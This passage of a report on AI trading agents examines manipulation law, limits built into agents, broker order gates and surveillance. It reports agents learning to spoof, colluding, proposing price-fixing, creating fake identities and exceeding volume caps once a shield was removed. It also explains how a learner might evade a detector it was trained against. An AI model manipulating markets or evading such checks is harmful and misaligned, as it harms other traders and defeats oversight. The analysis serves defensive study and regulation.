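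The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. Two weeks after that deadline, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported finding no public reply.

### British warnings about responsibility

Bank of England officials have been more open about the gaps in their rules. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules*. She thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action and suggested that better accountability rules might be needed.

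Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had already warned in a May 2024 speech that trading agents might collude in ways that evade detection, and said that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. That makes clear who answers for the agent at a bank, where a named manager can stop the program, but a retail customer with an AI assistant has no such manager.

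Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 with "Principals and Agents", listed in the Bank of England's *Speeches* (2026). Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported Hall's view that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Liquidity also matters in deciding how strict the law should be, because market makers supply much of it and might withdraw some if ordinary cancellations became legally risky.

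### Should US law adopt an effect test?

*Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, 2021) argues that opaque trading algorithms can undermine laws based on intent and causation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) goes further, arguing that outsiders may be unable to verify an agent's objectives at all. If so, a rule that depends on the agent's purpose will often be unenforceable, but the agent's orders and their effects will still be on record.

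An effect test would let US regulators act when nobody knew what an agent was doing. A court can attribute a human trader's intent to the firm, so a firm now gains an advantage by replacing that trader with a self-taught program. An effect test would also remove that advantage.

The main objection to these rules is that honest market makers also cancel most of their orders and move prices as they do so. In Nandi and colleagues' simulator, an honest program gained more from the price response than the deceptive sequences did. A rule based only on cancellations, price moves and profits could easily punish the wrong trader.

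Even a modest reaction from market makers would be expensive. If fear of fines led them to widen a stock's spread from two cents to three, anyone who bought or sold immediately would pay half a cent more per share. On a million such shares a day, that comes to $5,000, the amount that 1,250 of the $4 spoofs in the first section would earn.

Experience in Europe suggests that the damage need not be this severe. The EU has used an effect test since its first market abuse directive in 2003, and market makers still operate there. But this may be partly because regulators have shown restraint. If they mostly pursue cases that look deliberate, we can learn little from Europe's experience about a system that automatically fined every misleading pattern.

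### Negligence and strict liability

Another option is a negligence rule, which makes companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care. A builder might then have to test an agent in a market where other traders react to its orders, monitor it after release and withdraw it if it starts to manipulate.

The recklessness standard gives developers a reason not to test their agents, because a developer that never tests can claim ignorance. A negligence rule would correct this, since the failure to test could itself create liability. But there is no agreement on what counts as adequate testing, and a test that seemed thorough before release may look careless after something goes wrong.

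The standard could also vary with the defendant. The FCA expected more of Walter because he was an experienced trader. A court could likewise expect a trading firm to run simulations, but expect a retail customer only to respond to clear warnings.

Strict liability would make whoever deploys an agent pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Regulators would not have to explain the agent's decisions or judge whether it was tested well enough. Strict liability would also do more than a negligence rule to discourage companies from deploying agents that remain dangerous after careful testing.

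Byrd's experiment shows why the law's measure of harm matters. A fine of three times his spoofing learner's profit would cover less than 3% of what the order-book followers lost. The simulation exaggerates those losses, but in a real market a manipulator's profit can also be much smaller than the harm.

Full compensation also has problems. A customer with $1,700 can't pay for large losses, so the threat of owing millions deters them little more than the threat of losing the account. The victims would also have to show how much of their loss came from the fake orders. In Byrd's market, most of the money went to other traders who had done nothing wrong, so neither the agent's owner nor its broker would have it to return. A builder or broker could buy insurance, but high premiums might drive small companies out of the business.

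### Objective standards for agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin suggest how to adapt laws that depend on intent. They argue that the law should judge AI programs by objective standards and hold the people and companies that use them responsible. Courts could presume that an agent intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or require its operators to take reasonable care.

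A rule that counts foreseeing an effect as intending it is difficult to apply to an order book. A market maker can foresee that a large bid will raise the price and that cancelling it will lower the price again, so much of ordinary market making would look like spoofing under this rule.

A narrower question, raised in the first section, is whether the agent would have placed the order if no other trader could see it. The judge in Neil Phillips's case gave the jury a similar test. The question can be easier to answer for software than for a human defendant, because investigators may be able to run the same agent again under changed conditions. One run would prove little, since a language model can respond differently each time, but a consistent difference over many runs would be useful evidence.

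Some traders have honest reasons to consider who will see an order. A large investor might hide part of a purchase so that others don't raise their prices first, and a market maker might change its quotes to attract customers. The test would therefore have to be whether the agent placed the displayed order to get it filled, not just whether it considered how others would react.

Even a good objective test is a poor basis for imprisoning someone, because it might show that an agent placed deceptive orders without showing that its owner did anything blameworthy. Lawmakers could reserve prison for people who intended the manipulation and still let a regulator stop the agent and recover its profits without proving intent. Companies that build agents, sell them or handle their orders could be fined for negligence. This would put honest market makers at less risk than automatic fines would, especially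 if the regulator had to show that the displayed orders were not meant to trade.

No version of the spoofing rules would deal well with the cautious learning programs that Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied, because the programs' orders were all genuine. European regulators might argue that the programs kept prices at an "artificial level", but the regulators would first have to establish what the price would have been if each program had traded more aggressively.

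## Limits built into the agent: its actions, its reward and its instructions

Legal action usually comes after an agent has misled someone. Whoever builds or sets up the agent can make that less likely beforehand by removing some of its actions, changing the reward it learns from, or giving it written rules. Removing actions works for both agents that learn from rewards and language-model agents. Changing the reward affects an agent only during training, and written rules help only if the agent can interpret text.

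### Removing cancellation

A spoofer has to withdraw its deceptive orders before anyone fills them, so an agent that can't cancel orders can't spoof in the usual way. Byrd's restricted learner, which could only buy, sell or wait, had a detector score of almost zero. It still earned $405 a day, and on the few days when it lost money, the average loss was $195.

That learner couldn't post bids either, so its results don't show what losing cancellation alone would cost. Suppose an agent bids $10.01 for 100 shares and the company then announces a product recall. As the price drops to $9.50, someone sells to the agent at $10.01, and it loses $51 that a prompt cancellation would have saved. To avoid this, the agent could use only market orders, but it would then pay the spread on every trade. Without cancellation, a market maker could hardly operate.

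The builder also has to remove substitutes for cancellation. An agent that can replace an order with a smaller one, or set orders to expire after five seconds, can still withdraw a large bid.

A milder limit lets the agent cancel orders but trade in only one direction at a time. In *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, Borjigin and He (2025) trained an agent that could only sell, so it could neither trade with itself nor display bids to help its sales. A retail agent could follow a similar rule for each stock and never sell while it has a bid open. This rule would prevent some harmless combinations, such as a take-profit order alongside a bid in case the price dips. The agent might also still display a bid, cancel it and sell before the price settled back.

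None of these limits prevents manipulation through real trades. The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained pushed up the price just by buying, and an agent that buys Bitcoin to win a bet on its price can do so without cancelling any orders.

### Choosing a language-model agent's tools

A language-model agent can act only through the tools it has, so its builder can restrict what it trades and whom it can reach.

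One simple restriction is to limit the agent to a list of heavily traded assets. A small account can't noticeably move the price of a very large company's shares, but it might move that of a small crypto token. Keeping the agent out of thinly traded markets removes most of the profit from pushing prices, without anyone having to recognise manipulation. However, the customer can't use the agent to trade new tokens or shares in small companies.

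The list should also account for the time of day. Neil Phillips moved the dollar-rand exchange rate early on 26 December, when few people were trading, and an agent that runs overnight may find similarly few people trading assets that are busy during the day. A builder can also avoid giving one agent access to both a prediction market and the asset whose price settles that market's bets.

An agent that can't publish anything can't spread a takeover rumour. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids using agents for artificial engagement on social media, but removing the means to post is safer than relying on a ban. The agents in AISI's July test had open internet access and used it to create fake identities. Leaving out a social media tool isn't enough if the agent has a browser that is logged in to the customer's accounts. With read-only access to news and prices, the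 agent could still do most of its research.

Software outside the model should enforce these limits, because a model can misread an instruction or come across text that contradicts it. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) describes such software for crypto trading. The software treats every request from the trading strategy as untrusted, since a malicious prompt or a false story may have influenced it. For example, it scales down a request to put half the account into one trade with fivefold borrowing. It also enforces waiting periods and limits how often the agent can trade. These controls mainly protect the account's owner, and an agent that spoofed slowly enough could stay within them.

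### Discounting suspicious profits

Byrd wanted a learner that could still post and cancel bids but had less to gain from spoofing. Whenever the learner closed a position at a profit, his spoofing detector scored its last 20 messages to the exchange, and the learner received

r′ = r · (1 − Θ)

Here r is the original reward and Θ is the detector's score, from 0 (no sign of spoofing) to 1. A gain of $100 with a score of 0.8 therefore counts as only $20, so the learner would do better with an honest sale that gains $30.

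But if the honest sale would have gained only $10, spoofing still pays more. At a score of 0.8, a suspicious trade is still the better choice whenever it earns more than five times as much as an honest one. Byrd's unguided learner earned about 150 times as much as the restricted one, so the detector's score would have to be above 0.993 to make the restricted learner's strategy more attractive.

### Making suspicious actions less likely

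Byrd's other method, action re-ranking, changes how the learner chooses its next action. The learner normally picks at random, with each action's probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is its estimate of that action's reward. Before each choice, the software adds each possible action to the recent history and runs the detector on the result to get a score, Θ. It then replaces that action's Q with Q · (1 − Θ).

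Suppose Q is 3 for posting a large bid and 1 for waiting. The odds of posting the bid are e³ to e¹, or about 20.1 to 2.7, so the learner posts it 88% of the time. If the detector scores the bid at 0.9 and waiting at 0, the bid's value falls to 0.3 and the learner posts it 33% of the time. Even a score of 1 would only reduce this to 27%, so re-ranking makes an action less likely but doesn't rule it out.

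The formula also makes a suspicious action more likely when the learner expects that action to lose money. If Q is −2 and the detector's score is 0.9, the new value is −0.2. Subtracting a penalty from Q would avoid this problem.

### Is the remaining profit clean?

Both methods reduced the detector's average score, or activation, by at least 90% and left the learner with about a third of its profit. They also eliminated its rare but catastrophic losses.

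| Learner | Detector activation | Learner's daily profit | Daily result of a typical order-book follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| All six actions, no guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| All six actions, discounted reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| All six actions, re-ranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the guided learners made a good profit without learning to spoof. The activation figures only weakly support this, because the same detector was used to guide the learners and to evaluate them. A learner that loses reward whenever the detector reacts will tend to find profitable behaviour that the detector misses, whether or not that behaviour is honest.

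In an earlier test, the detector had missed only one of about 17,000 message sequences from hand-written spoofing programs and raised 36 false alarms on about half a million other sequences. But those programs followed fixed rules and did not adapt to avoid detection. Because the detector ignores price and size, a learning agent might lower the score the detector gives it by changing only the sequence of its sales and cancellations, while still displaying bids that aren't meant to be filled. Byrd cites work in which Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman trained a spoofer to avoid detection by disguising its orders as market making.

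The order-book followers' losses, which don't depend on the detector, fell by almost 90% with either method, so the guidance prevented a great deal of harm. But each follower still lost nearly 50 times as much as it did alongside the restricted learner.

Those losses don't prove that the guided learners were spoofing, since a genuine bid for 2,500 shares could mislead the same followers. Neither of Byrd's honest comparison traders posted a bid below the market price, so there is no measure of how much harm honest bids of that kind would do. It would help to know how often other traders filled the guided learners' bids, a figure that was strong evidence against Michael Coscia in his case. A detector that played no part in training would also give a fairer test.

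Byrd acknowledges that his methods can discourage only behaviour the detector can detect, and he recommends using several detectors. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes a broader system with four layers of controls. One layer sits beside each model, and the firm, its regulators and independent auditors would supply the others, so the check built into the agent would not be the only one on its conduct.

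### A learner behind a shield

Some limits are precise enough for software to enforce every time. Borjigin and He trained an agent that had to sell 100,000 shares on two exchanges over a simulated day. Each minute, it chose how many shares to offer on each exchange and the lowest price it would accept. Its trades could not exceed 10% of an exchange's volume, and it could not offer shares too far below the best bid.

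During training, the learner received a penalty whenever it chose an action that would break a limit. A program called a shield also changed any forbidden order to the nearest permitted one. For example, if the learner placed an order to sell 1,500 shares on an exchange where about 10,000 were trading that minute, the shield reduced the order to 1,000.

| | With shield | Without shield |
|---|---|---|
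| Average trading cost | 0.0215% | 0.0205% |
| Largest share of a minute's volume | 9.8% | 15.3% |
| Breaches per day | 0 | 1.7 |

On a $5 million order, the difference in cost is $50, which is not statistically significant. Tightening the cap from 10% of trading volume to 5% raised the average cost to about 0.035%.

The researchers also switched off the shield partway through some runs. The learner soon began to exceed the cap, and in one case it sold about 20% of a minute's volume. The penalties in training had evidently not taught it to stay under the cap when nothing enforced it. Other agents could also exceed their limits if their builders remove the shield after training.

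A shield doesn't have to interfere often. In *Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2026), a learning program that managed a portfolio made choices that would have broken its risk limit on only 51 of 1,256 trading days. A shield that corrected the program only on those days preserved more of its original strategy than one that adjusted its choices every day.

These limits cover trade size, price and risk. A shield against spoofing would be much harder to build. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) says the method's main drawback is that it needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. A volume cap only requires comparing two numbers, but the actions involved in spoofing are not always unsafe. A large bid is harmless if the agent wants to buy the shares, and cancelling it is harmless if bad news has just arrived.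 Borjigin and He's shield has no rule against spoofing, and they could not test its rule against self-trading because their learner only sold.

### What model developers forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) both forbid fraud and illegal activity, but neither mentions market manipulation by name. Anthropic also bans fake personas and holds users responsible for what their agents do through connected tools.

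The rules on human review are more specific, and they fit poorly with the services brokers now offer. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a personalised recommendation to buy or sell particular investments before anyone acts on it. OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes financial actions without human review. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to automate stock trading at all. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Terms* (2026), Anthropic's terms in May barred customers from relying on its services to buy or sell securities.

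Yet Robinhood and Interactive Brokers let customers stop approving each order, even when the agent runs on one of these companies' models. The brokers may have separate agreements, since OpenAI says it can grant exceptions to particular partners. It is also unclear whether a trade in a $1,700 account counts as high-stakes.

These policies restrict customers, many of whom have probably never read them. They influence an agent's orders only if the developer trains the model to follow them or notices a breach and cuts off the customer's access. A developer checking the model's output might see nothing wrong if the agent placed and cancelled bids without explaining why.

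Training affects an agent's behaviour more directly, but it doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will be lawful. Claude Opus 5 proposed price-fixing even after recognising that it could be illegal. A developer could train a model on simulated trading and discount suspicious profits, as Byrd did. But Byrd tested that method only on a simple learner, and a language model that already knows how market surveillance works might find ways around the detector sooner.

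### Writing a goal that includes its limits

A customer can't retrain the model but can choose what to ask for. An instruction to "maximise profit" leaves the agent to work out which methods the customer would reject. When Luo and colleagues told agents only to maximise profit, instead of to earn good returns within the rules, the share of orders that broke a rule nearly doubled for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Much of the increase came from the agents trading in more sessions, so stating the limits may have helped partly by making them less active.

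Small changes in wording can matter too. Luo and colleagues rephrased and reordered the prompt without changing the rules or the goal. The share of Astra's orders that the software rejected rose from 7.7% to 11.6% with one version and to 9.3% with another. Fable's share fell from 12.0% to 9.5% with one and rose to 12.9% with the other. There were too few sessions to rule out chance, but a builder would be wise to test the exact wording customers will use.

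Specific instructions may work better than general ones. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues showed Fable another model's orders and that model's reasons for them. Fable approved 14.8% of the orders that broke the simulator's rules. When the researchers told it to check each order against the available cash, the holdings, the price limit and so on, it approved only 1.6%. The same instruction had no clear effect on the other three models. Judging another model's order is also easier than restraining one's own.

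A customer who wants to grow a portfolio might therefore write something like this:

> Grow this account over several years using broad funds and shares in large companies. Place an order only if you want it to fill. Never trade to move a price or to make a market look busier. Check your open orders before placing a new one. Do not post or send messages about anything the account holds. If you can't find a suitable trade, do nothing and tell me why.

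The sentence about wanting an order to fill describes spoofing in terms the agent can apply to its next order, even if it doesn't recognise the tactic by name. Checking open orders should prevent some self-matches. In the market-making test by Nandi and colleagues, a one-sentence conduct reminder made self-matches rarer for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The last sentence gives the agent an acceptable way to fail.

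That last sentence would be little help if the customer also demanded 5% a month. In the simulated metal auctions, a warning about collusion made almost no difference once the sellers were under pressure to make a profit. A customer who sets limits should also choose a profit target the agent can reach within those limits.

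## Checks on orders before and after they reach the market

An agent's orders must pass through a broker's computers, where order gates can block them before they reach the market and surveillance rules can flag them afterwards. Neither check needs access to the agent's reasoning, so a broker can apply the same checks to learning traders and language-model agents.

### What an order gate checks

Nandi and colleagues tested gates in their own simulator, where other traders usually kept 10 lots at each price. The researchers chose the limits in this table for their experiments, and none is a legal threshold.

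| Check | Limit in the simulator | Example of a rejected order |
|---|---|---|
| Position limit | 100 lots, counting every open order as filled | A bid for 20 lots from an account that holds 60 and already has bids for 30 |
| Order size | Twice the usual quantity at the best price, here 20 lots | A bid for 60 lots |
| Price levels | Two prices on each side | A bid at a third price |
| Self-match prevention | No trades between the account's own orders | A bid at $10.02 while the account is offering to sell at $10.02 |
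| Total displayed quantity | Twice the usual quantity on each side, here 20 lots | A bid for 10 lots when the account already has bids for 20 |
| Cancellation throttle | At least 20 orders in the past half hour, with cancellations above 90% of that number | Any new order |

The position limit is based on the worst case, in which other traders fill every open order before the agent's next pass. Self-match prevention stops the accident described earlier, in which a market maker raises its bid to the price of its own old sell order. The agent has to cancel the old order before bidding again.

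The throttle targets accounts that cancel nearly everything they place, which can easily include a market maker. Suppose an agent posts one bid and one offer every minute, cancelling the previous pair first, and nobody trades with it. After ten minutes, it has placed 20 orders and cancelled them all, so the gate rejects the next pair. The agent can still cancel orders, but it can't place new ones until its earliest orders are more than half an hour old.

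### Splitting a large order

Suppose an agent submits a bid for 60 lots. The gate rejects it because the limit for one order is 20. The agent then sends six bids for 10 lots each, all at the same price. Each bid is within the size limit, together they occupy only one price, and none would trade with the account's own orders. Without a cap on the total, the gate accepts all six, and the order book shows 60 lots at that price.

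With the cap, the gate accepts the first two bids, which bring the total to 20 lots. The third would bring it to 30, so the gate rejects it and the three that follow.

An agent could split an order this way without meaning to evade a limit, and the cap works whether or not it means to. An agent that reads that its order was "too large" may just try again with smaller ones.

The cap reduces the effect on the price without eliminating it. In the earlier example of a book with 30 lots on each side, a 60-lot bid raised the imbalance to 0.5, while the 20 lots allowed by the cap would raise it to 0.25. Nandi and colleagues ran a script that repeatedly displayed six 10-lot orders, traded on the other side and cancelled what was left. With price responses estimated from Microsoft and Intel shares, the cap cut the script's gain from those responses by almost half.

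The gate also applies the cap only when a new order arrives. If other traders withdraw their orders, 20 lots might become most of what is left in the book, and the gate would do nothing about it.

### What the law requires and what it leaves to the firm

In the US, the main rule on checking orders before they reach the market is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) says that a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that appear erroneous or that break any regulatory requirement the broker has to meet before entering an order. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so it can't leave them to its customer or to the company that made the customer's AI model. The checks must be automatic and run before the trade, according to a summary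 in JD Supra.

The ban on spoofing is hard to enforce before an order reaches the market because spoofing depends on an intent to cancel, which a single new order does not show. Pre-trade checks can only limit the means of spoofing, such as large displayed orders and constant cancellation.

The European Union's rules are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, lists the checks that firms that use algorithmic trading must run on every order.

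| Check | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Position limit | Credit and capital limits | Limits on positions, market risk and credit risk |
| Order size | Orders that appear erroneous | Maximum value and volume of an order |
| Self-match prevention | Not named | Not named among the pre-trade checks |
| Total displayed quantity | Not named | Not named |
| Cancellation throttle | Not named | Maximum number of messages, including cancellations |

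RTS 6 also requires a "kill" function that immediately cancels any or all of a firm's open orders, including those of its clients. This matters for AI agents because disconnecting a model stops new orders but doesn't by itself cancel those already in the order book. Another required control disables an automated strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a member of staff switches it back on. It's unclear how a firm would count the runs of a language-model agent that may do something different each time.

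It is unclear whether RTS 6 covers a broker whose customer connects an AI assistant. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, treats a firm as engaged in algorithmic trading if it executes orders that another market participant's algorithm generated. Human approval of each order doesn't change this if a program chose the price, size or timing. That reading would probably include a broker that passes on an agent's orders, although ESMA's example involves two firms and the briefing is not binding.

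None of these rules contains a number like Nandi and colleagues' 20 lots. The SEC asks for "reasonably designed" controls, and RTS 6 refers to orders of "uncommonly large" size. ESMA leaves the limits to each firm, which should consider its risk tolerance and each asset's liquidity. It also expects firms to account for signals from reinforcement learning and generative AI when they design these checks.

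Firms still have to defend the limits they choose. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of its examiners' findings, criticises firms for not setting their own thresholds. An older edition mentions firms that could not show their credit and capital limits were reasonable.

ESMA also says that traders should not be able to get round a block by splitting a rejected order into pieces. When a firm's own program splits a large order, the firm should check the running total as well as each piece. That check would catch the six bids if a program had split one 60-lot order, but perhaps not if an agent had decided on each bid separately.

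Besides these "hard" blocks, ESMA recommends "soft" blocks, which warn a trader, who can then confirm the order. For an autonomous agent, a person would have to confirm the order, because the warning would not be an independent check if the agent could confirm its own orders.

FINRA's guidance is mostly about supervision. Nandi and colleagues cite a 2015 notice suggesting that a trading algorithm be tested by people who did not write it. FINRA's newest report, published on 7 December, recommends giving AI agents narrow access, logging their activity in detail and deciding in advance who can shut them down (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). It also recommends keeping agents out of trading systems altogether. That advice is for agents used by brokerage firms, but the agents that customers now connect to their accounts do have access to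 trading systems.

### Why a market-wide measure misses a small agent

European exchanges run their own price and size checks, and they also measure how many orders lead to trades. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017), known as RTS 9, requires them to calculate this ratio for each member and each instrument at least once per trading session:

ratio = (number of orders / number of transactions) − 1

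In the order-to-trade ratio, a new limit order counts as one order, and so does its cancellation. If an agent places 20 limit orders, cancels 19 and has one filled, its ratio is 39/1 − 1 = 38.

But the exchange calculates the ratio for its member, the broker, rather than for each customer. If the broker's other customers send 10,000 orders for the same share that day and all of them fill, the agent raises the broker's ratio from 0 to only about 0.004. Only the broker is likely to notice one small account with an unusual number of cancellations. RTS 9 also requires a ratio based on volume, but it sets no numerical maximum for either ratio.

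### What the gates cost honest traders

In Nandi and colleagues' market-making test, the full set of checks reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's two-sided fills, the lots it both bought and sold, by about 15%. Of the 89 orders the gate rejected, 63 would have placed the model at a third price on one side, 16 would have traded against its own orders, and nine would have exceeded the cap on total displayed quantity.

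The limit on price levels therefore caused most of the drop in performance, even though Sonnet's quotes at several prices had never triggered an alert without a gate. A broker could relax that limit and keep the other checks, but it would then rely on surveillance to catch layering. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 made about as many two-sided fills with the gate as without it, but because of the cap it completed about five percentage points less of its purchase task.

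The researchers also ran scripts that did not manipulate the market, including market makers and programs that bought a large quantity in small pieces. A cap of twice the usual quantity barely affected the buying programs or a small market maker. When the researchers lowered the cap to the usual quantity, one of the buying programs completed 20 percentage points less of its order. The cap of 10 lots almost entirely shut out a large market maker that quoted 12 lots at a time.

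The throttle can reduce trading even more over a longer period. In hour-long sessions, the large market maker traded an average of 301 lots without a gate and 74 with the cap and throttle. The throttle alone rejected about 169 of its orders per session.

A patient market maker, which changed its quotes less often, traded 31% less under the looser cap, but its profit did not change detectably and it ended with less unsold stock. Fewer quotes from honest dealers could still widen spreads across the market.

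### How surveillance rules catch honest market makers

A pre-trade check must accept or reject each order as it arrives, but a surveillance rule can use what happened after the order arrived. Nandi and colleagues' rules for spoofing and layering test for a combination of features, each of which ordinary market making can also produce.

| Feature | Why it suggests spoofing | Why an honest market maker has it |
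|---|---|---|
| Large size | A larger order suggests more demand or supply | Dealers who serve large customers need large quotes |
| Close to the best price | Other traders are more likely to react to it | Quotes far from the best price rarely fill |
| Quick cancellation | The spoofer wants the order gone before it fills | Quotes go out of date when the price moves |
| Little or none of the order filled | The spoofer never wanted the trade | Most quotes get replaced before anyone accepts them |
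| Fill on the other side | The spoofer profits from this trade | The dealer always quotes both sides, and often only one fills |

Ordinary market making can leave the same records as spoofing. Suppose a market maker bids for 40 lots at $10.00 and offers 40 at $10.02, and a customer buys all 40. The market maker now expects the price to rise, so it cancels its bid and posts a new one at $10.01. It has sold 40 lots and, seconds later, withdrawn a large unfilled bid close to the best price, as a spoofer who wanted to sell 40 lots might have done.

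Small details of a rule can determine whether it flags an honest trader. The rules in this study counted only orders that the trader cancelled within 180 seconds. One honest market maker set off alerts in 39 of 40 sessions when it replaced its quotes every 170 seconds, but none when it replaced them every 190 seconds for the same purpose.

A shorter window would spare that market maker but miss more manipulation. Widening the window from 120 to 180 seconds raised detections from 10 of the 15 cases to all 15. The researchers chose the new window after studying those same cases, so the perfect score is partly a result of tuning.

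The European rule RTS 6 requires firms to run automated surveillance of their own and their clients' orders and to review it every year, including how well it limits false alerts and missed cases. Alerts about disorderly trading must appear within five seconds, but alerts about possible manipulation can arrive as late as the next trading day. An agent could therefore trade for a whole day before anyone looks at a suspected case of spoofing.

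In the US, FINRA's examiners have found firms that did no post-trade reviews for potential manipulation. Better alert thresholds would not help those firms detect manipulation by their customers.

### When zero alerts tell a broker nothing

Nandi and colleagues' gates eliminated every self-match alert from the language models, but this was guaranteed because the gates reject any order that would cause a self-match. Sonnet still submitted 16 such orders, which the gates rejected.

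The cap on total displayed quantity has the same effect on another alert. One surveillance rule adds up the orders an account displays near the best price on one side while it trades on the other. The rule raises an alert if those orders total at least 30 lots and the account later cancels them quickly, with almost none filled. The gate's cap of 20 lots is below that threshold.

This alert can never appear when the gate is on. The gate accepts an order only if the account's total on that side, including the new order, is at most 20 lots, so those orders total at most 20 lots when the last of them enters the book. No order can grow after the gate accepts it, so the total can only fall as other traders fill the orders or the agent cancels them. When the account trades on the other side, the total is therefore still at most 20 lots, below the 30 required for the alert.

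The argument holds even if the usual quantity in the market changes between orders. Let D be the largest usual quantity at the time any of the orders arrived. The gate allowed a total of at most 2D when it accepted the last order, while the alert rule requires at least 3D. The argument also holds for any other pair of limits in which the gate's multiple is smaller than the alert's.

The script with six 10-lot orders is an example. The rules for a single large order and for several price levels flagged none of its 40 sessions. After the researchers added the rule that totals the orders, it flagged all 40. When they switched on the cap, the number of flagged sessions fell back to zero, but that drop doesn't measure the rule's accuracy.

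When a broker reports zero alerts from gated agents, the figure may therefore reflect only how strict its gate is. An honest agent and one that tried to display 60 lots every minute would produce the same count. Records of rejected orders would distinguish them better, and ESMA expects firms to keep statistics on how often their pre-trade controls trigger. Rejections still need interpretation, because Sonnet's 63 rejected quotes at a third price were probably ordinary market making.

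### A detector trained on examples

A broker can train a statistical model on examples of honest and manipulative trading instead of writing rules by hand. Nandi and colleagues trained one that used seven features of a session, including the share of displayed quantity that the account cancelled and how much it cancelled soon after a trade on the other side. They compared the model with their written rules and with a simple count of orders per trade, similar to the European ratio. The manipulative sessions in this table used randomly generated schedules of displayed orders.

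| Detector | Manipulative sessions flagged | Large market maker's sessions flagged | Other honest sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 64 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Orders per trade | 99 of 100 | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| Trained detector | 100 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 |

The trained detector also caught all 2,400 other manipulative sessions in the test. Automated search can find manipulative patterns that fixed rules miss, so detection that doesn't depend only on such rules is valuable.

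The detector would probably not match this perfect record on a real exchange. Its training and test examples came from the same family of schedules. Its strongest clue was that the manipulative scripts traded with market orders, while the honest ones mostly waited for others to trade with them. That difference came from how the researchers wrote the scripts, and many honest investors use market orders.

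The trained detector flagged only 3% of all honest sessions, but all of them belonged to the large market maker. Suppose 1,000 of a broker's customers run agents that quote like that market maker, and one of them starts to spoof. The detector would flag the spoofer and about 150 honest customers. If the broker automatically suspended everyone the detector flagged, nearly all the suspensions would be mistakes. It makes more sense to use the alerts to decide which accounts a person should examine.

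A detector can also look accurate while missing almost all spoofing. If only one moment in a hundred involves spoofing, a program that always answers no is right 99% of the time. Koduru tested two detectors in a simulated market where spoofing was rare. One had learned by trial and error, and the other gave GPT-4 a snapshot of market data and asked for a yes-or-no answer. The first was right about 99% of the time but hardly ever identified real spoofing, and GPT-4 never answered yes. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a newer one would have the same difficulty because a single snapshot can't show whether a displayed order is about to disappear.

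### What one broker cannot see

A surveillance rule can only use the orders a broker has. RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor trading across markets, but only trading under the firm's own trading code. Nandi and colleagues' simulator had one monitored account and one asset, so their results don't measure how much this limit weakens surveillance.

An AI agent makes it easier to trade through several firms at once. Coinbase, like Robinhood, lets customers connect ChatGPT and Claude to their accounts, according to The News International. If an agent places its displayed order through one broker and trades on the other side through another, neither broker sees the full pattern. Pre-trade checks have the same gap, because each broker applies its cap only to the orders it receives.

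Self-match prevention fails in a similar way. Two agents working for the same customer at different brokers could trade with each other, and each broker's records would show an ordinary trade with an unrelated party. The exchange would have both orders, but it might not know that both came from the same customer.

Some problems involve many accounts at a single broker, which does have the information to detect them. In the earlier example of a hundred $1,700 accounts buying the same thinly traded share, each order was small enough to pass checks applied to one account at a time, but together they came to $170,000 in a market that trades $200,000 a day. A limit on all the broker's customers combined would catch this, and RTS 6 calls for controls on a firm's total exposure where appropriate. The broker would then have to decide whose orders to reject, even though none of the customers had done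 anything wrong.

Manipulation through social media is harder still to detect. A broker can see from its own records that an agent bought a small company's shares on Monday and sold them on Wednesday after the price jumped, but not that the agent posted a takeover rumour on Tuesday. The broker could watch for sales that follow a burst of online attention, but many honest investors also sell after a jump, and the broker would still have to connect an anonymous post to its customer.

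Criminals already exploit these gaps. Almazora reports that FINRA has seen a notable increase in hijacked brokerage accounts over the past year, and that the hijackers increasingly use stolen employee logins to push up the prices of small stocks and thinly traded options. The accounts that buy may belong to innocent customers, while the person who profits holds the shares elsewhere.

Brokers can learn some of what they can't see themselves by warning one another. In March, FINRA launched a centre where firms share information about fraud and cyberattacks, and more than 1,300 had joined by November. A warning about a stock that criminals are pumping could help other brokers stop customers' agents from buying it. The centre is less likely to help with an agent that manipulates a market on its own, because a broker that sees only half the pattern may not realise there is anything to report.

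## Auditing an agent: tests, records and evidence of purpose

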